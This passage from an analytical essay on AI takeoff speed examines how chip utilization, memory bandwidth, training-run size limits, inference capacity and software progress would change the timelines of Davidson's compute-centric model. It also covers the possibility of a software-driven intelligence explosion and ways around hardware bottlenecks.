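A constant error in utilization shifts both milestones by about the same amount. For example, if utilization halves before AI can automate 20% of tasks, each milestone arrives about 11 months late at the later growth rate of 1.12 doublings a year. Takeoff still lasts 8.9 years.

If the loss comes between the milestones, it delays only the second, and takeoff lasts 9.8 years. Doubling utilization at the same point would shorten takeoff to 8.0 years. A new chip or number format could cause such a change partway through takeoff.

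Early losses are an exception. Davidson estimated that developers had room to raise the training share by 3–4 OOMs in 2022 but would have only 1–2 OOMs left by 2030, because the largest runs would grow faster than the world's stock of chips. The room would therefore shrink by about a quarter of an OOM a year. A delay of 9 to 11 months would use up roughly 0.2 OOMs of it before takeoff began, and takeoff would then last about seven months longer. The full model holds the remaining room constant between 2030 and the wake-up, so a delay in that period would have no such effect.

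### A ceiling on training runs

Slower hardware progress delays the predicted takeoff, but a limit on the size of a training run can prevent it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that latency makes three-month runs impossible beyond about $10^{31}$ FLOP. If full automation takes $10^{36}$ effective FLOP and physical runs stop at $10^{31}$, software progress has to supply the other five orders of magnitude, however much developers spend.

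At Davidson's rate of one doubling every 2.2 years, five orders of magnitude of software progress take 36.5 years from 2020. At threefold a year, the estimate in the 2025 update, they take 10.5 years, ending around 2030. The uncertainty about software is far larger than any plausible error in hardware growth. Most measurements in particular areas of AI showed software doubling every one to two years, but Davidson chose a slower rate because he thought algorithms for training fully general AI would improve more slowly.

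The ceiling's effect on takeoff speed depends on how much software has improved by the time takeoff starts. Starting takeoff requires $10^{32}$ effective FLOP, so with better software, the run at that point uses less physical compute and is further below the ceiling.

| Software gain since 2020, at start of takeoff | Physical run at start | Software still needed if runs reach the ceiling | Takeoff at Davidson's software rate | Takeoff at threefold a year |
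|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 29 years | 8.4 years |
| 100-fold | $10^{30}$ | 3 OOMs | 22 | 6.3 |
| 1,000-fold | $10^{29}$ | 2 OOMs | 15 | 4.4 |
| 10,000-fold | $10^{28}$ | 1 OOM | 8.9 | 4.4 |

Without a ceiling, the last two columns would be 8.9 and 4.4 years in every row. If software has improved threefold a year since 2020, it passes 1,000-fold in 2026, and from that point the ceiling adds no time to takeoff. If software has instead doubled every 2.5 years, Davidson's rate for the period before the wake-up, it has improved only about sixfold, and the ceiling could lengthen takeoff from nine years to several decades.

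The requirement of $10^{36}$ may also be far too high. The 2025 update estimates that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and infers that full automation takes only $2 \times 10^{32}$ effective FLOP. With a ceiling of $10^{31}$ physical FLOP, software would have to contribute a factor of 20. If software were 1,000 times better than in 2020, the training run would need $2 \times 10^{29}$ physical FLOP. Epoch AI expected runs of that size to be possible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit and chip manufacturing the next. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, still considered it feasible for compute to keep growing at its current pace until then. A developer on this path would probably never get near the latency limit.

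A ceiling might also slow software progress. In Davidson's model, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. A reviewer disputes this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, citing measurements of two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with the 0.18 power of training compute. If that rule holds for larger runs, switching to the transformer would multiply effective compute by about 10 in a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, 175 at $10^{31}$ and 1,400 at $10^{36}$. Stopping at $10^{31}$ rather than $10^{36}$ would therefore make the gain from each advance of this kind 8 times smaller.

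The size of this effect is very uncertain because the reviewer's example extrapolates a single architectural change over many orders of magnitude. The effect also makes Davidson's forecast too slow, since later algorithms would help large runs more than he allows for. The ceiling would remove only some of that extra progress.

### Too few chips to run the AI

Replacing everyone who does cognitive work requires a capable AI and enough compute to run all the copies needed, but runtime compute is rarely the constraint in Davidson's model. Under his best-guess assumptions, developers with enough compute for a training run of $10^{36}$ effective FLOP could also run about 10 trillion copies of the trained AI. At 8% utilization, the figure calculated earlier for an H100 serving long conversations, they could still run 800 billion. At 0.3%, the figure for single-user generation, they could run more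 than 30 billion.

The surplus shrinks if AI is easier to train. A training run of $2 \times 10^{32}$ effective FLOP is 5,000 times smaller, so if the stock of chips scales down with it and each copy needs as much compute as before, developers could run only 2 billion copies. At 8% utilization, that falls to 160 million, which is many times the number of AI researchers but too few to replace a world workforce of more than three billion. With a low training requirement, memory bandwidth could therefore delay the end of takeoff even after developers have a sufficiently capable model.

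The delay might be short. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while Davidson's growth rates for spending and hardware imply only a 1.6-fold increase. If compute keeps tripling every year and better software cuts the compute each copy needs to a third, capacity grows ninefold a year and makes up a twelvefold loss in about 14 months. But other users will compete for the same chips, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

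Fewer copies would also contribute less to research, but the loss is smaller than the shortage. Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output, and a very large number of AI workers can multiply it by up to four again. Davidson's assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another gives the size of that second factor:

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\,n^{-0.5} + \frac{1}{2}\right)^{-2}$$

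Here $n$ is AI output per automated task divided by human output per remaining task. If $n$ is 100, total research output rises 6.6-fold. With a twelfth as many AI copies, it rises 4.4-fold, leaving output a third lower. If $n$ is 10,000, the same shortage reduces output by only 5%, because the tasks left to people are already the main constraint.

In the model, runtime compute can also make up for a smaller training run. Davidson's example uses the same exchange rate as GATE, with 100 times the thinking time making up for having a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, a twelvefold loss of inference capacity is equivalent to losing 0.54 OOMs of training, or about 1.6 years of growth without help from AI. The loss would delay both milestones if developers relied on extra thinking time for both, and would lengthen takeoff by up to 1.6 years if they needed it only for the hardest tasks.

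The same exchange works in reverse when inference capacity grows faster than FLOP. In the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, inference capacity grew 4.6-fold and FLOP grew 2.6-fold. That difference is equivalent to 0.12 OOMs of training, so one such year shortens the crossing by about four months. If the difference persisted for the whole crossing, the 4-OOM gap would take 6.5 years to cross instead of 8.9. It is unlikely to persist, because much of it probably comes from a one-time change in the mix of chips.

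### When AI speeds up research

The calculations so far assume that AI contributes nothing to its own development. Davidson's full model, which includes several delays that the short calculation ignores, gives a takeoff of about 12 years without AI's help and about 5 years when AI automates part of the economy and of hardware and software research.

If slower hardware lengthened takeoff in the same proportion as in the short calculation, the 5-year takeoff would last 5.9 years with half the growth in usable FLOP/\$ and 7.1 years with none. These estimates are crude because slower hardware would also postpone the help from AI, lengthening the delay, while faster software progress near the end would shorten it. Finding the combined effect would require rerunning the model.

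Davidson's sensitivity analysis suggests that hardware is secondary in the full model too. He varied each input from a conservative to an aggressive value and listed the seven that changed takeoff speed most. Returns to hardware research aren't among them. The training requirement ranks first, the effective FLOP gap second, returns to software research fourth, and the limit on trading training for thinking time seventh.

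The short calculation agrees with this. Hardware returns are the number of times FLOP/\$ doubles for each doubling of cumulative research spending, about 5.2 by Davidson's estimate. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that they were as high as 7.1 between 1970 and 2008 and as low as 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. If FLOP/\$ growth changes in proportion to returns, the highest value gives a crossing time of 8.0 years and the lowest gives 9.4. But halving the growth of usable FLOP/\$ would require returns of 2.6, well below the lowest value in the report. A failure that large could still have a large effect, even though ordinary variation in returns ranks low.

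The reviewer also objects that the analysis changes one input while holding the others at their defaults. An input that hardly matters at the defaults might matter a great deal when another input also changes. Hardware returns are a plausible example, because they become more important when spending stalls, as the 2025 growth rates showed, and when software returns are poor.

The model requires the fastest hardware progress near the end of takeoff. The median doubling time for FLOP/\$ falls from 3.1 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years two years before and 0.3 years one year before. For utilization to hold steady in that last year, memory and network bandwidth would also have to double about every four months. In the update's central scenario, hardware efficiency improves by around 4 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, while software improves by 6 or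 7.

About three quarters of the growth in those two years comes after full automation, when takeoff by Davidson's definition is already over. The bandwidth assumption therefore matters more for how quickly AI then comes to far exceed human ability than for the 20%-to-100% period. Davidson expects that later stage to take less than a year, mainly because of software.

### Whether software could do it alone

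If AI could improve its own algorithms quickly enough without new chips, slow progress in bandwidth would hardly matter. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this is a real possibility. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and they find evidence that this feedback could overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this loop, with research labor rising in proportion to software quality and compute for experiments held constant.

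Researchers need that compute to test their ideas, and the dispute is largely about whether more labor can make up for a fixed supply of it. Let $R$ be all the research done so far, $S$ the level of software, $r$ the returns to research and $\beta$ the share of research effort that comes from labor, with the rest coming from experiments. In the simplest version, with compute fixed,

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto S^{\beta}, \qquad S \propto R^{\,r} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{\,r\beta}$$

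Progress accelerates if $r\beta$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less, where $\beta$ is labor's share of research effort. Davidson's estimate for software is $r = 1.25$, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research gives 1.25 doublings of software. At that value, progress would accelerate if research were all labor, but not if experiments accounted for a fifth or more of research effort. If $r$ were 2, experiments would have to account for at least half to stop the acceleration.

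This version assumes that enough labor can always make up for a lack of experiments. Davidson's own assumption about substitution between tasks is stricter. Under it, unlimited labor speeds up research at most fourfold if experiments make up half the work, and at most 25-fold if they make up a fifth.

A 25-fold speedup is still large, but its returns diminish quickly. Davidson expects cumulative spending on software research to grow by 25% a year, so the total so far equals about four years of current effort. A year at 25 times the normal pace would multiply that total by 7 and improve software 12-fold. A second year would improve it only 2.2-fold. With a fourfold speedup, the gains would be 2.4-fold and then 1.7-fold. Under these assumptions, limited experiments would allow a burst of progress but prevent an explosion.

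Davidson thought an explosion driven by software alone was more likely than not once AI matched human professionals at all cognitive tasks, but he allowed that progress could be held up by experiments that need a lot of compute, or by having to repeat training runs that take months. Tadepalli's view that extra compute helped cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence for a compute bottleneck. However, compute and AI assistance grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, and nobody has observed a company whose research labor grew a hundredfold while its compute stayed the same.

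Low utilization slows progress more when research depends more on experiments. If the chips available for experiments deliver half the expected computation, progress is 13% slower in the generous version, where experiments make up a fifth of research effort. In the stricter version, progress is half as fast once research reaches the limit where more labor no longer helps. Later trends in chip design matter less in either case, because a takeoff driven by software mostly uses chips that already exist.

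AI researchers could also recover some of the lost computation by writing better software for those chips. If training runs at 40% of peak throughput, better software can speed it up by at most a factor of 2.5 in total. Attention during text generation may have more room to improve, but only through algorithms that move less data.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that automated research will probably still produce explosive growth, but that the usual argument leaves out how quickly researchers become able to use more effort in parallel. If a million AI researchers mostly get in one another's way, running more of them adds little, and the speed of each one matters more. A shortage of copies would then delay takeoff less than Davidson's model implies, while slow memory and long delays between chips would delay it more, because they limit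 how fast a single copy can think.

### Working around the bottleneck

If arithmetic becomes cheap while bandwidth stays expensive, chip designers can correct the imbalance by spending less on arithmetic and more on bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how widely AI agents vary in the operations they need per unit of bandwidth and per unit of memory capacity. It predicts more specialized hardware as a result, including processors, memory and networks.

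Chip designers can reduce the delay by shifting spending from arithmetic to bandwidth. Suppose a chip's cost is initially split evenly between arithmetic and data movement, and arithmetic per dollar doubles every 3 years but bandwidth per dollar only every 6. If the split stays fixed, a memory-bound workload speeds up only as fast as bandwidth per dollar improves, and crossing the 4-OOM gap takes 10.4 years. If designers keep shifting money to bandwidth so that neither part sits idle, it takes 9.8 years, which removes about 40% of the delay.

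Rebalancing helps less when data movement already dominates the cost. Cotra put communication at 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. Starting from 75%, the crossing takes 10.2 years. Rebalancing also helps less over time, because bandwidth eventually makes up nearly all of the cost and usable FLOP/\$ then grows at the slower rate. It therefore helps most when the shortfall lasts years rather than decades, which is probably the more relevant case for takeoff.

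Algorithms that move less data can also help. To offset a halving of growth in usable FLOP/\$, software efficiency would have to double every 1.6 years instead of every 2.2. That looks achievable, since current estimates put its growth at threefold a year. But those estimates may already include gains from smaller caches and sparser models, and counting these gains twice would overstate how much algorithms can help. For the largest runs, algorithms are the main remedy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnect may allow runs at most two orders of magnitude larger, and that going further requires larger batches or wider, shallower models.

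Finally, research funding can shift toward the bottleneck. Davidson's model measures research effort by spending on all semiconductor research, about \$80 billion in 2022. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that research aimed specifically at AI chips is much smaller and probably more relevant in the short term. A small, young field can also respond faster to extra funding. When spending has grown by 5% a year for a long time, total past research equals about 20 years of the current budget, and doubling the budget adds 10% to that total in the first year. Nvidia's research spending grew by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. At that rate, the total equals about five years of the current budget, and doubling the budget adds 38% in the first year.

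A determined effort to improve memory and networks could show results within a few years, much less than the model's lag of more than ten years. AI could speed this up, though Davidson guesses that even unlimited AI researchers would accelerate hardware research only about 100-fold without more laboratories and equipment. Manufacturers would then have to produce the new designs in quantity. A takeoff of five or ten years leaves time for that, but in a takeoff of one or two years, most of the benefit would probably arrive after AI could already do all cognitive work.
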